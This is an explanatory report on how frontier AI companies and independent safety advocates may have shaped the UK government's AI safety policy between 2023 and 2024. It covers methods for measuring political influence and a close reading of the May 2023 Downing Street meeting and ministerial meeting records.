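# Frontier AI companies and independent safety advocates as influences on early UK AI safety policy

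## The companies, the safety researchers and the policy they tried to shape

Early UK AI safety policy means the measures that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government took between March 2023 and July 2024 to deal with frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. In March 2023, ministers planned no new law, regulator or special rules for these models. By July 2024, Britain still had no new law, but it had a state body that tests the models. It had also hosted the first international summit on AI safety and co-hosted a second, where the developers made voluntary commitments (public promises with no legal force).

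Observers credit or blame two groups for this turn. The first is the companies that build the models, above all Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is a loose collection of researchers, nonprofits and campaigners outside the companies who press for action on severe risks from advanced AI. This report calls them "independent safety advocates", although how independent they are is disputed.

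### Light touch, 2018 to 2023

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented her department's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, which is a formal statement of policy on which the government invites comments. It left AI to Britain's existing regulators, such as those for data protection, equality and financial services. Each was to apply five principles in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest a decision. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to oblige regulators to take account of them later, but only if monitoring showed a need. The white paper proposed no new AI regulator and, "initially", no new legislation.

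The reasoning was that the risk lies in what people do with the technology. Donelan's example was that using a chatbot to summarise a long article is very different from using it for medical advice. This reasoning works less well for a foundation model, which a developer trains on vast quantities of data and other firms adapt for many purposes, because a defect in the model can pass into every product built on it. The department's officials acknowledged that large language models, the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall squarely within any one regulator's remit. But they thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action", which might stifle innovation. They offered monitoring instead, and asked for views on tracking the computing power used to train models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size.

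Little of this was new. In 2018 Theresa May's government had agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". The government repeated this position in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, but promised to consider cutting existing rules or adding new ones across all sectors as alternatives. By July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, ministers had largely made up their minds. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), they proposed to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". Regulators were to try guidance and voluntary measures first, and to focus on serious risks rather than "hypothetical" ones. Nadine Dorries, then the responsible minister, used the phrase "light-touch" in the foreword.

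So the company heads who came to Downing Street in May 2023 cannot have caused the light-touch approach, though business may still have influenced it. The trade body techUK had already argued for risk-based rules that would not duplicate existing ones, and in *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022) it welcomed the July plan on the day it came out. DeepMind also mattered to ministers long before anyone campaigned. In an essay of early 2024, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, cited an estimate that Britain's share of citations among the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 percent with DeepMind and 1.9 percent without it. Ministers called the country an AI superpower largely because of this one Google subsidiary, so they probably needed little persuading to regulate it lightly.

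Official concern about catastrophe also predates 2023. In its 2021 strategy, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a future system with broad human-level abilities and aims that differ from ours. The white paper proposed a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covers, including existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. It cited evidence from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, one of the advocates, for its proposal to track computing power. For the idea that governments should monitor AI development, it cited a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone, who later joined the centre, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. These footnotes are weak evidence of influence, but they show that officials knew the work of both the companies and the advocates before the events of spring 2023, and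 that members of the two groups were already writing together.

### Who was involved

Google DeepMind, the British company among the three, began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own Google Brain laboratory in April 2023. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit and became widely known through ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. All three companies compete to build the most capable models, and their leaders have all warned publicly that such models could be extremely dangerous.

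The advocates are more of a mixture:

- The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that grew out of an Oxford University institute, studies how states could regulate frontier AI.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, advises British officials on extreme risks. Its staff helped to write a guide for UK policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues' *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023).
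- The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.
- The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- ARC Evals, now METR, tests models for dangerous abilities, such as acting on their own over long stretches.
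- Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.

The safety advocates did not all want the same thing. While the Future of Life Institute was demanding a halt to training, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told the government in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* that it was "pleased" with the white paper, particularly its admission that foundation models might need different treatment. Some advocates share funders and former colleagues with the companies.

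A handful of people acted as intermediaries between these groups and the Prime Minister. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written that spring against a reckless race to build artificial general intelligence, took charge in June 2023 of the Foundation Model Taskforce (the 2023 Taskforce), which became the AI Safety Institute (the Institute, or AISI; since February 2025 the AI Security Institute). Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and investor, prepared the Bletchley Park summit as Sunak's representative. An older channel closed at about the same time. The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that had advised the government since 2019, met for the last time on 21 June 2023 (Seger, 2024, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*), three days after the government named Hogarth.

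Other civil society groups were much less involved in these decisions and complained about it. These unions, rights groups and research institutes care mainly about harms people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. They include the Trades Union Congress, Open Rights Group, Amnesty International and the Ada Lovelace Institute.

### March 2023 to July 2024

The fullest history of the period is *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It is therefore an interested party's account, though the order of events is not in dispute.

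- March 2023: the government announces the 2023 Taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a pause.
- 29 March 2023: Donelan presents the white paper.
- 24 April 2023: the government gives the 2023 Taskforce an initial £100 million.
- 24 May 2023: the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic meet Sunak in Downing Street.
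- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
- 7 June 2023: Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety.
- 12 June 2023: Sunak announces that the three companies will give the government early access to their models.
- 18 June 2023: the government names Hogarth as chair of the 2023 Taskforce.
- 31 August 2023: a House of Commons committee calls for an AI bill.
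- 7 September 2023: ministers rename the 2023 Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 26 October 2023: Sunak announces the Institute and declines to "rush to regulate".
- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union endorse a declaration at Bletchley Park.
- 6 February 2024: the government accepts that binding rules for the most capable models may become necessary, and proposes none.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies sign voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit.
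- 13 June 2024: Labour promises "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models.
- 4 July 2024: Labour wins the general election.

### Captured by the companies, or by "doomers"

Two popular accounts explain this sequence. According to the first, the companies captured the policy by talking up remote catastrophes, on which they were the obvious experts, so ministers turned to them for advice. On this account, attention moved away from harms that a regulator could have acted on at once, and the companies ended up with promises they had largely drafted themselves. More than 100 organisations took roughly this view in an open letter to Sunak two days before the Bletchley summit. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) summarises the letter's complaint that a "select few corporations" were trying to shape the rules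 while the workers and communities most affected remained on the margins. The Guardian presented the same argument at the end of that October under the headline *How the UK's emphasis on apocalyptic AI risk helps business*. The article quoted a lawyer from EPIC, an American privacy nonprofit, who criticised the "disproportionate focus on tech leaders' perspectives", and EPIC reprinted the criticism.

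The second account blames "doomers", an unfriendly name for people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster unless somebody intervenes. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Laurie Clarke gave this account its best-known form in a September 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. According to this account, a small network of believers got its people and papers close to ministers, and a government that had wanted growth ended up talking about extinction.

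Some facts support each account. The heads of the three companies did meet the Prime Minister, and by the election they still faced only voluntary commitments and no statute. But ministers had chosen light regulation before that meeting, and the companies had no obvious reason to want a state body testing their products, unless they expected a friendly one. On the safety advocates' side, Ritchie and colleagues list Hogarth among the signatories of the pause letter, and within three months of that letter he was running the 2023 Taskforce. But no pause followed, and *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch" the day after the extinction statement appeared with more than 350 signatures.

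Critics often made both charges together. In Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija objected both to "speculative discourses" about existential threats and to an agenda that "clearly favours interests of the tech industry". In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* offers a link between the two, arguing that talk of existential risk drew public and official attention away from laws that could have held the companies to account. If that is right, the two charges describe one process, in which the advocates helped the companies whether they meant to or not.

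A simpler reason both can look right is that the two groups wanted some of the same things. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a widely read proposal for regulating frontier AI, with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. When ministers then adopted the term "frontier AI", or concentrated on a few very large models and left the rest of the industry alone, someone watching only one of the groups would have concluded that it had won. Decisions on which the groups wanted different things should be better evidence of influence. A pause is the clearest case, and a binding law may be another, though company leaders sometimes asked for regulation too. Their positions could also change. According to the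 same AI Now analysis, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months.

Both accounts also leave out the ministers' own motives. Sunak took office when productivity and business investment were both weak, and he looked to technology for growth. Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, introduced the 2023 Taskforce to Parliament as a "Government-industry team" that would build up British capability in foundation models. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", an ambition that would have appealed to a post-Brexit prime minister regardless of who had met him. The summit also had a British precedent in the Lords committee's 2018 proposal for a global meeting in London on the ethics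 of AI by the end of 2019. When the committee proposed it, OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory and Anthropic did not exist.

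## How influence on a policy can be detected

A group influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without it. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. A minister can meet a company and then do what it wanted for unrelated reasons. Researchers can't observe what Rishi Sunak would have done in 2023 without Google DeepMind or the Center for AI Safety, so they have to infer it. They usually count contacts, ask insiders, compare the outcome with what each group wanted, or reconstruct the decision step by step.

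### Agenda, content and veto influence

A group has agenda influence if it gets decision-makers to take up an issue, content influence if it shapes what they decide, and veto influence if it stops or limits a measure. A group can have one kind of influence without the others. For example, if advocates persuaded ministers to worry about dangerous models, but the ministers then adopted a policy that the companies had drafted, the advocates would have had only agenda influence.

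Agenda influence happens early, often before there is a formal proposal to lobby about. In a hypothetical example from Dür, interest groups shape a proposal for a European directive before the European Commission approves it. A researcher who sees the directive pass with hardly any lobbying then wrongly concludes that the groups were ineffective. Veto influence is even harder to detect, because a proposal that lobbyists kill early may leave no public trace. A study that draws its cases from the Commission's published proposals will therefore understate lobbyists' influence.

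Researchers may discount a group's influence even when it visibly blocks a policy. In one case Dür discusses, an oil companies' forum prevented the creation of a European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür suggests that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, even if those aims are technical.

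### Counting meetings

Meetings are the easiest thing to measure. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that in 2023 industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held. Industry organisations had also hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington that year.

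These numbers show who had access to policymakers, but not what changed as a result. Groups sometimes lobby mainly to attract members or satisfy the ones they have. A powerful group may hardly need to lobby. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where the Commission probably anticipates how farmers will react before it proposes a reform. Dür also reports on an American project that followed 98 issues through Washington. A group's money only weakly predicted its success, and business was only slightly more successful than everyone else. Registers also leave out much of the contact that matters, such as the salon dinners and other social events that Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned.

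### Asking insiders

Researchers can also measure what political scientists call attributed influence, by surveying groups about their own or their rivals' influence or by asking outside experts. In principle the answers cover every channel, including private conversations that no register records.

But the method measures reputation, and people have reasons to distort their answers. A campaign group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, while a company may downplay its influence to avoid provoking an opposing campaign. Dür notes that in European trade policy, nonprofits complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the nonprofits. Outside experts have less at stake, but they may repeat what everyone believes, such as that big companies are powerful.

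The study by Wei and colleagues is the best-known application of this approach to AI. It examines regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. This definition excludes bad policies that ministers chose unprompted and good policies that companies asked for.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, most of them American. Three interviews were with people at European think tanks and one was with a policy expert at a British think tank. Nobody they approached was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels through which companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

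| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem and the priorities | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies put their case to policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold, select or distort information | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers favour the views of people they look up to | 7 |
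| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and their coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians or their staff | 4 |
| Revolving door | People move between companies and government | 3–6 |
| Relationship networks | Policymakers favour the views of people they know | 3–6 |
| Group identity | Policymakers favour people they see as their own kind | 3–6 |
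| Private regulator capture | Companies influence auditors or standards bodies | 3–6 |
| Public relations | Companies campaign to the public | 3–6 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies use procedure to cause delay | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies swamp officials with material | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or other harm | 0 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the older worry that large firms would use strict rules to shut out competitors. The British expert described companies hosting workshops where they help define the main risks of AI, and worried that turning a political question into a technical one pushes civil society groups aside. Critics of the Bletchley summit made much the same complaint.

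The counts show how many experts, when shown the list, thought each channel important. I would not read them as a ranking of how well the channels work. The sample was small and not random. The study covers only the influence of companies on American policy, so it cannot show whether companies mattered more than safety advocates. Several of the channels would suit advocates just as well, since they too can frame a problem, fund academics or take jobs in government.

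A larger study has a similar limit. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles, some from the months around the Bletchley summit, and found 249 instances. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled most of these differences by discussion, but two informed readers working separately evidently do not reliably recognise capture.

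### Comparing wishes with outcomes

Preference attainment avoids opinion by measuring how close a decision came to what each group wanted. In one version that Dür describes, the researcher places the government's first position, its final position and the group's ideal on a scale, and then calculates:

influence = |ideal − first position| − |ideal − final position|

The vertical bars mean distance in either direction. In an invented example, 0 stands for no rules on frontier AI and 10 for a strict licensing system, and ministers move from 2 to 4. Advocates who wanted 8 go from 6 points away to 4, so they score +2. Companies that wanted 1 go from 1 point away to 3, so they score −2.

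The companies may have had influence even though the advocates appear to have won. If ministers would have gone to 6 had the companies kept quiet, the companies moved the decision 2 points their way and still got a negative score. Political scientists call this counteractive lobbying, and the formula cannot detect it. The formula also cannot distinguish influence from luck, because a group that wanted what ministers were going to do anyway may appear to have won.

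The ideal points are also uncertain because researchers mostly see groups' stated positions, which may be tactical. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Wins also differ in importance. Dür points out that a group that gets its way on a fifth of the issues looks weak unless those issues include everything it cared about.

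The method's great advantage is that it can detect influence that nobody saw being exercised. That includes structural power, where a government defers to a company because the company holds something the government needs. In the classic case, ministers avoid a tax because firms might invest in factories elsewhere, even if no firm has said so. Frontier AI companies also hold the models and much of the knowledge of how they work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the resulting policy.

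Structural power matters a good deal in Britain's case because a government that wants to test a model but has no law to compel access needs the company's cooperation. Officials might ask for less than they want because they expect a refusal, and the meeting records would then show a friendly discussion without lobbying. Advocates have less of this power. They cannot withhold a model, but they can supply expertise and staff to a government that is short of both.

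### Process tracing

The remaining method, process tracing, is to reconstruct how a decision came about and test rival explanations against the details. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that helps to tell one explanation from another. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts such evidence into four tests, according to whether it must exist if the explanation is true and whether it would be surprising if the explanation were false.

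- **Hoop test:** the evidence must exist if the explanation is true, but could easily exist anyway. A murder suspect must have been in the area. Failing the test eliminates the explanation, while passing it proves little.
- **Smoking-gun test:** the evidence need not exist, but almost nothing else would account for it. Passing strongly supports the explanation, while failing does it little harm.
- **Doubly decisive test:** the evidence must exist and only one explanation accounts for it, as when a bank's camera films the robbers' faces. Such tests are rare.
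- **Straw-in-the-wind test:** the evidence leans one way and settles nothing.

The claim that the Downing Street meeting of May 2023 produced Britain's light-touch approach fails a hoop test, a condition a claim must meet to be true, because the approach came first. The white paper's citations of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are straws in the wind, which suggest influence but don't establish it. A smoking gun, which would be strong evidence of influence, might be an email in which an official pastes a company's paragraph into a draft policy. If no such email is found, the company may still have written the policy, since governments publish few of their drafts.

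Collier warns against applying these labels rigidly, because the weight of a clue depends on what the researcher assumes. In one of his examples, from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a suspect passes a hoop test because he has a possible murder weapon. But he looks timid, and the victim died from a savage blow. If we assume that a timid-looking man could not have struck that blow, the suspect fails a hoop test and we have to rule him out.

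Dür's main worry about process tracing is that evidence may be missing. If lobbying happened in private, a strict researcher finds a gap in the causal chain and concludes that there was no influence. Process tracing therefore tends to underestimate influence, while preference attainment tends to overestimate it. Dür recommends combining the two methods, although this takes more work and creates a problem if their results disagree.

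### A worked example with invented numbers

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop Van Evera's four tests. In their view, evidence differs only in strength, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can handle all of it. The researcher lists rival explanations and gives each a starting probability. For each piece of evidence, the researcher then estimates how probable it would be if each explanation were true, which is called the likelihood. The researcher multiplies each explanation's starting probability by its likelihood, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

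Rival explanations for a policy need to be specific, because the strength of the evidence depends on the alternative. A suspect's glove at a crime scene is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible culprit is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possibility is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. "Somebody else did it" and "it wasn't the companies" are both too vague to establish how probable the evidence would be if they were true.

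Now take a simplified version of an episode from 2023, in which the British government asked the companies for their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, with which officials could run and study it themselves) and then dropped the request. Three explanations of the policy start level: the companies led it, the advocates led it, or officials would have acted anyway. **All the probabilities below are invented.**

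| Explanation | Start | Likelihood of the request | After the request | Likelihood of dropping it | After dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies led | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Advocates led | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Officials would have acted anyway | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The request is strong evidence against company influence, because the companies were very unlikely to have steered ministers towards asking for their most valuable property. The decision to drop it makes company influence slightly more likely. The final weight is 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the companies and 0.20 for each of the other two explanations. These add up to 0.49, so the probability for the companies is 0.09 / 0.49, or about 0.18.

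The likelihoods in the second step have to take account of the evidence from the first. The 0.9 is the chance that a government following the companies' lead would drop the request *given that it had already made it*. Fairfield and Charman stress this because pieces of evidence often overlap, and a researcher who treats them as separate will count the shared information twice.

The result is not very firm. A government close to the companies could still open with a bold request, to look tough before settling for less. If we raise the likelihood of that from 0.1 to 0.3, the final probabilities become 0.40 for the companies and 0.30 for each of the others, which puts the companies ahead. Keeping the original likelihoods but giving the companies a starting probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each produces the same final probabilities. One could also argue that advocates in charge of the policy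 would never have given up the weights. Cutting the likelihood of that from 0.4 to 0.1 gives final probabilities of 0.26 for the companies, 0.15 for the advocates and 0.59 for the officials.

Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, which they define, by analogy with sound, as ten times the logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of a thousand to one, as decisive. In the original example, the two events together favour the advocates over the companies by about 3.5 decibels, slightly more than the smallest change in sound that people notice, which is roughly 3 decibels.

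They also advise treating an interview as evidence that a particular person *said* something, which is different from the thing being true. If a president's adviser says that a reform passed because of the president's stirring public appeals, we should ask how likely the adviser would be to say so if the real reason was bribery, and the answer is probably quite likely. The same caution applies to a British official who credits the advocates, or a company executive who credits the Prime Minister.

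Fairfield and Charman admit that numbers like these are partly arbitrary. I think the method is useful mainly for showing where people disagree. Two people arguing about whether the companies captured British policy may discover that they actually disagree about the figure of 0.1. Evaluators have also applied Bayesian process tracing to campaigning. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, by Befani and Stedman-Bryce, uses a campaign for universal health care in Ghana as its example.

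### When either cause would have been enough

All of these methods work poorly when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that two causes were each sufficient to produce it. Suppose that the advocates' warnings alone would have led ministers to set up a testing body, and that the ministers' ambition to make Britain a leader in AI would also have been enough. Ministers would still have set up the body if only one of these causes had been absent. Asking of each cause whether the outcome would have happened without it therefore seems to show that neither mattered.

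Fairfield and Charman generally handle overlapping causes by treating the combination as a separate explanation. In the example about weights, "officials would have acted anyway" includes the possibility that the advocates' pressure would also have been enough. We can split it into officials alone and "either would have been enough", then start again with a probability of one quarter for each of the four explanations. Suppose that under the new explanation the probability of the request is 0.6, since both causes favour it, and the probability of dropping it is 0.4. With the same evidence as before, the new explanation's final probability is 0.33, compared with 0.27 each for the advocates alone and the officials alone, and 0.12 for the companies.

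The details of a decision may be better evidence of what influenced it than the decision itself. Two causes may each have been enough to produce a testing body, but perhaps only one explains why the body tests for particular dangers or why companies take part voluntarily.

### Four questions for each decision

George and Bennett (2005), in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, recommend asking the same questions of every case. Otherwise each case study follows whatever records happen to be available, and nobody can compare the results. For the British decisions, four questions seem most useful:

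1. **Who proposed it first?** A group cannot have caused a proposal that existed before it got involved. Being first is weaker evidence, because ministers may have reached the same idea independently.
2. **Who had access to ministers?** Meetings and other contact gave a group the opportunity to persuade. A group without them could still have worked through officials or the press, and a company with structural power may not have needed them.
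3. **Whose stated wishes differed?** Decisions that suited both the companies and the advocates are little help here.
4. **What happened where they differed?** Even a clear defeat needs care, since the losing side may have prevented something it would have liked even less.

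## The Downing Street meeting of May 2023 and the promise of early access to models

On the evening of 24 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Rishi Sunak at 10 Downing Street. Nineteen days later, Sunak announced that their companies would give his government early access to their models, which no other government had obtained. People can cite the meeting as evidence either that the companies captured British policy or that Sunak got the better of them.

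### Two accounts of the meeting

The official account is the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the three chief executives. Chloe Smith, standing in for Michelle Donelan as Secretary of State, also attended. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as safety measures and "voluntary actions that labs are considering to manage the risks". Sunak defended the white paper's approach as "agile". The chief executives agreed to work closely with the 2023 Taskforce, and the wording suggests that this work would mainly involve using AI to improve public services. The statement does not mention a summit or access to models.

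The phrase "existential threats" was striking because the Prime Minister was now using such language jointly with the heads of the companies, though the white paper had mentioned existential risks two months earlier. "Voluntary actions" was less of a departure, since the white paper had proposed no law for these companies. The phrase refers to steps the companies were already considering, which is at most weak evidence that they influenced the content of the policy.

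TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, based partly on accounts from two people with knowledge of it. Sunak and his officials sat across the Cabinet table from the chief executives and some of their advisers. After a polite discussion of what AI could do for the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit and got each of them to agree that the 2023 Taskforce could test their latest models before release.

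In this account, the government raised the dangers and asked for access, and the companies agreed. The surprise is a little hard to believe, though. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) gives the purpose of the 24 May roundtable as "the risks and opportunities from frontier AI development". It also lists a meeting between Sunak and DeepMind alone on 24 April, about the "opportunities and risks" of frontier AI and Britain's role in developing it. So DeepMind, at least, had probably heard the Prime Minister talk about risks a month before. But officials write these descriptions afterwards, and the current version of the list dates from 19 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, when they had good reason to stress the risks.

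TIME does not say which side its two sources were on. Someone from Downing Street would have an obvious motive for saying that the Prime Minister pressed three powerful men, and might well say so even if one of Altman's aides had raised the subject first. The main reason to believe the account is that the government later made demands the companies disliked, which suggests that it had its own aims.

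It is less clear how firm the promise was in May. If the chief executives had plainly agreed to pre-release testing, Downing Street would have had good reason to announce it that evening. The executives most likely agreed in principle and left their staff to negotiate the text, which would fit TIME's report that the government and the companies negotiated the wording of the June announcement.

### The statement that had not come out yet

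TIME's account also has a problem with dates. The declaration it describes can only be the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting at which TIME says Sunak asked the three men about it.

This isn't impossible. According to Hayward, more than 350 people had signed, and collecting that many signatures would have taken more than a day. The chief executives may have signed by 24 May, and somebody may have shown Sunak the text in advance. If so, an American nonprofit's unpublished statement would have reached the Prime Minister and shaped what he said to the companies, which would be some of the best evidence of the advocates' influence in this period. But no document or named witness supports it.

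A memory slip seems much more likely. TIME published its account twenty months later, when the extinction statement was the best-known document of that spring. Sunak could have asked the three about their public warnings in general, and a source could have later linked his question to the statement. He is unlikely to have meant the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which none of the three had signed. TIME's description of the summit as one that Britain "was planning to host that November" also suggests hindsight. Sunak did not announce a summit until 7 June, and on 12 June he said only that it would take place "later this year".

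The error, if it is one, matters little, because the joint statement confirms that the men discussed existential threats on 24 May, whoever raised them. But TIME's story cannot show that the extinction statement prompted the discussion.

### What changed the language

The pause letter came early enough to have influenced policy, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. The press covered it on 29 March, the day Donelan presented the white paper. The Institute for Government cites a Politico headline from that day covering both, "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm".

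However, the letter had little visible effect on ministers for most of the eight weeks before the Downing Street meeting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the letter and had advised Downing Street, complained in LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023), published on 13 May, that ministers still favoured a light touch. He said they did so despite warnings from civil servants that AI could create an existential threat. If he was right, some of the pressure came from inside the government, though the officials may have got their concerns from the advocates' work.

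Sunak's tone changed soon afterwards. By 18 May he was promising "guardrails", according to LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), which covered threats to jobs and from disinformation but did not mention extinction. On the evening of the Downing Street meeting, Ebrahimi wrote in *Sunak discusses rules to limit risk of AI with tech leaders* that the Prime Minister had been "hardening his tone".

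Geoffrey Hinton may have contributed to this. Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May and began warning publicly about the technology as an independent scientist. He met Smith and her junior minister for AI, Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), on 10 May (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2023), and another junior minister, Alex Burghart, on 18 May to "discuss AI risks" (Cabinet Office, 2023). Both meetings took place in the fortnight before the government first used the phrase "existential threats" alongside the companies. This is only suggestive, because there is no record that he met Sunak. The G7 leaders had also discussed AI at their summit a few days before the joint statement of 24 May, which referred to what they had agreed.

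The extinction statement came too late to explain the language used on 24 May, unless Sunak had an advance copy, but its effect on later language is much easier to see. On 5 June, Matt Clifford, then advising Sunak, discussed "the kind of existential risk that I think the letter writers were talking about" in an interview reported in The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). He didn't say which letter, which shows how easily people conflated the two documents. A week later Sunak told a conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of "the most extreme risks of all". He quoted the statement itself on 26 October, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). This is close to conclusive evidence that the statement influenced what Sunak said in public, though a speechwriter may also quote a statement to support a policy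 that ministers have already chosen.

Even then, it is hard to say whose influence it was. A nonprofit wrote the statement and collected the signatures, but according to TIME, it frightened Sunak because the heads of the three companies had signed it. Without them, it would have been another warning from academics and campaigners, like the pause letter, which had also carried famous names. The advocates' more specific demand for a pause was unsuccessful, and neither the joint statement nor Sunak's June speech mentions one.

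### Nine private meetings to none

British ministers publish quarterly lists of their meetings with outside organisations. Between April and December 2023, Sunak, the DSIT ministers and the Cabinet Office ministers recorded nine meetings at which one of the three companies was the only outside organisation, and none with a safety nonprofit.

| Organisation | Alone with a minister | With other organisations |
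|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 0 | 2 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Cambridge) | 0 | 2 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 1 |
| Apollo Research | 0 | 1 |
| Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety, ARC Evals | 0 | 0 |

Sunak held only one of the nine meetings, with DeepMind in April. Donelan met DeepMind and Anthropic on successive days that week, and Smith met Amodei on 14 June, two days after Sunak announced the promise of access. DSIT listed one meeting each with DeepMind and Anthropic in late August, and DSIT (2024) listed one each with DeepMind and OpenAI on 9 October, both about the Bletchley summit. In the ninth, on 27 September, Anthropic met Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office gave the subject as "AI and AI risks".

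The nonprofits' meetings were much bigger. On 29 August, Donelan met Anthropic by itself and also held a roundtable with eight organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Apollo Research's only meeting was an October roundtable with more than 100 listed attendees. The Cambridge centre's two meetings and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's second meeting were about biology rather than AI.

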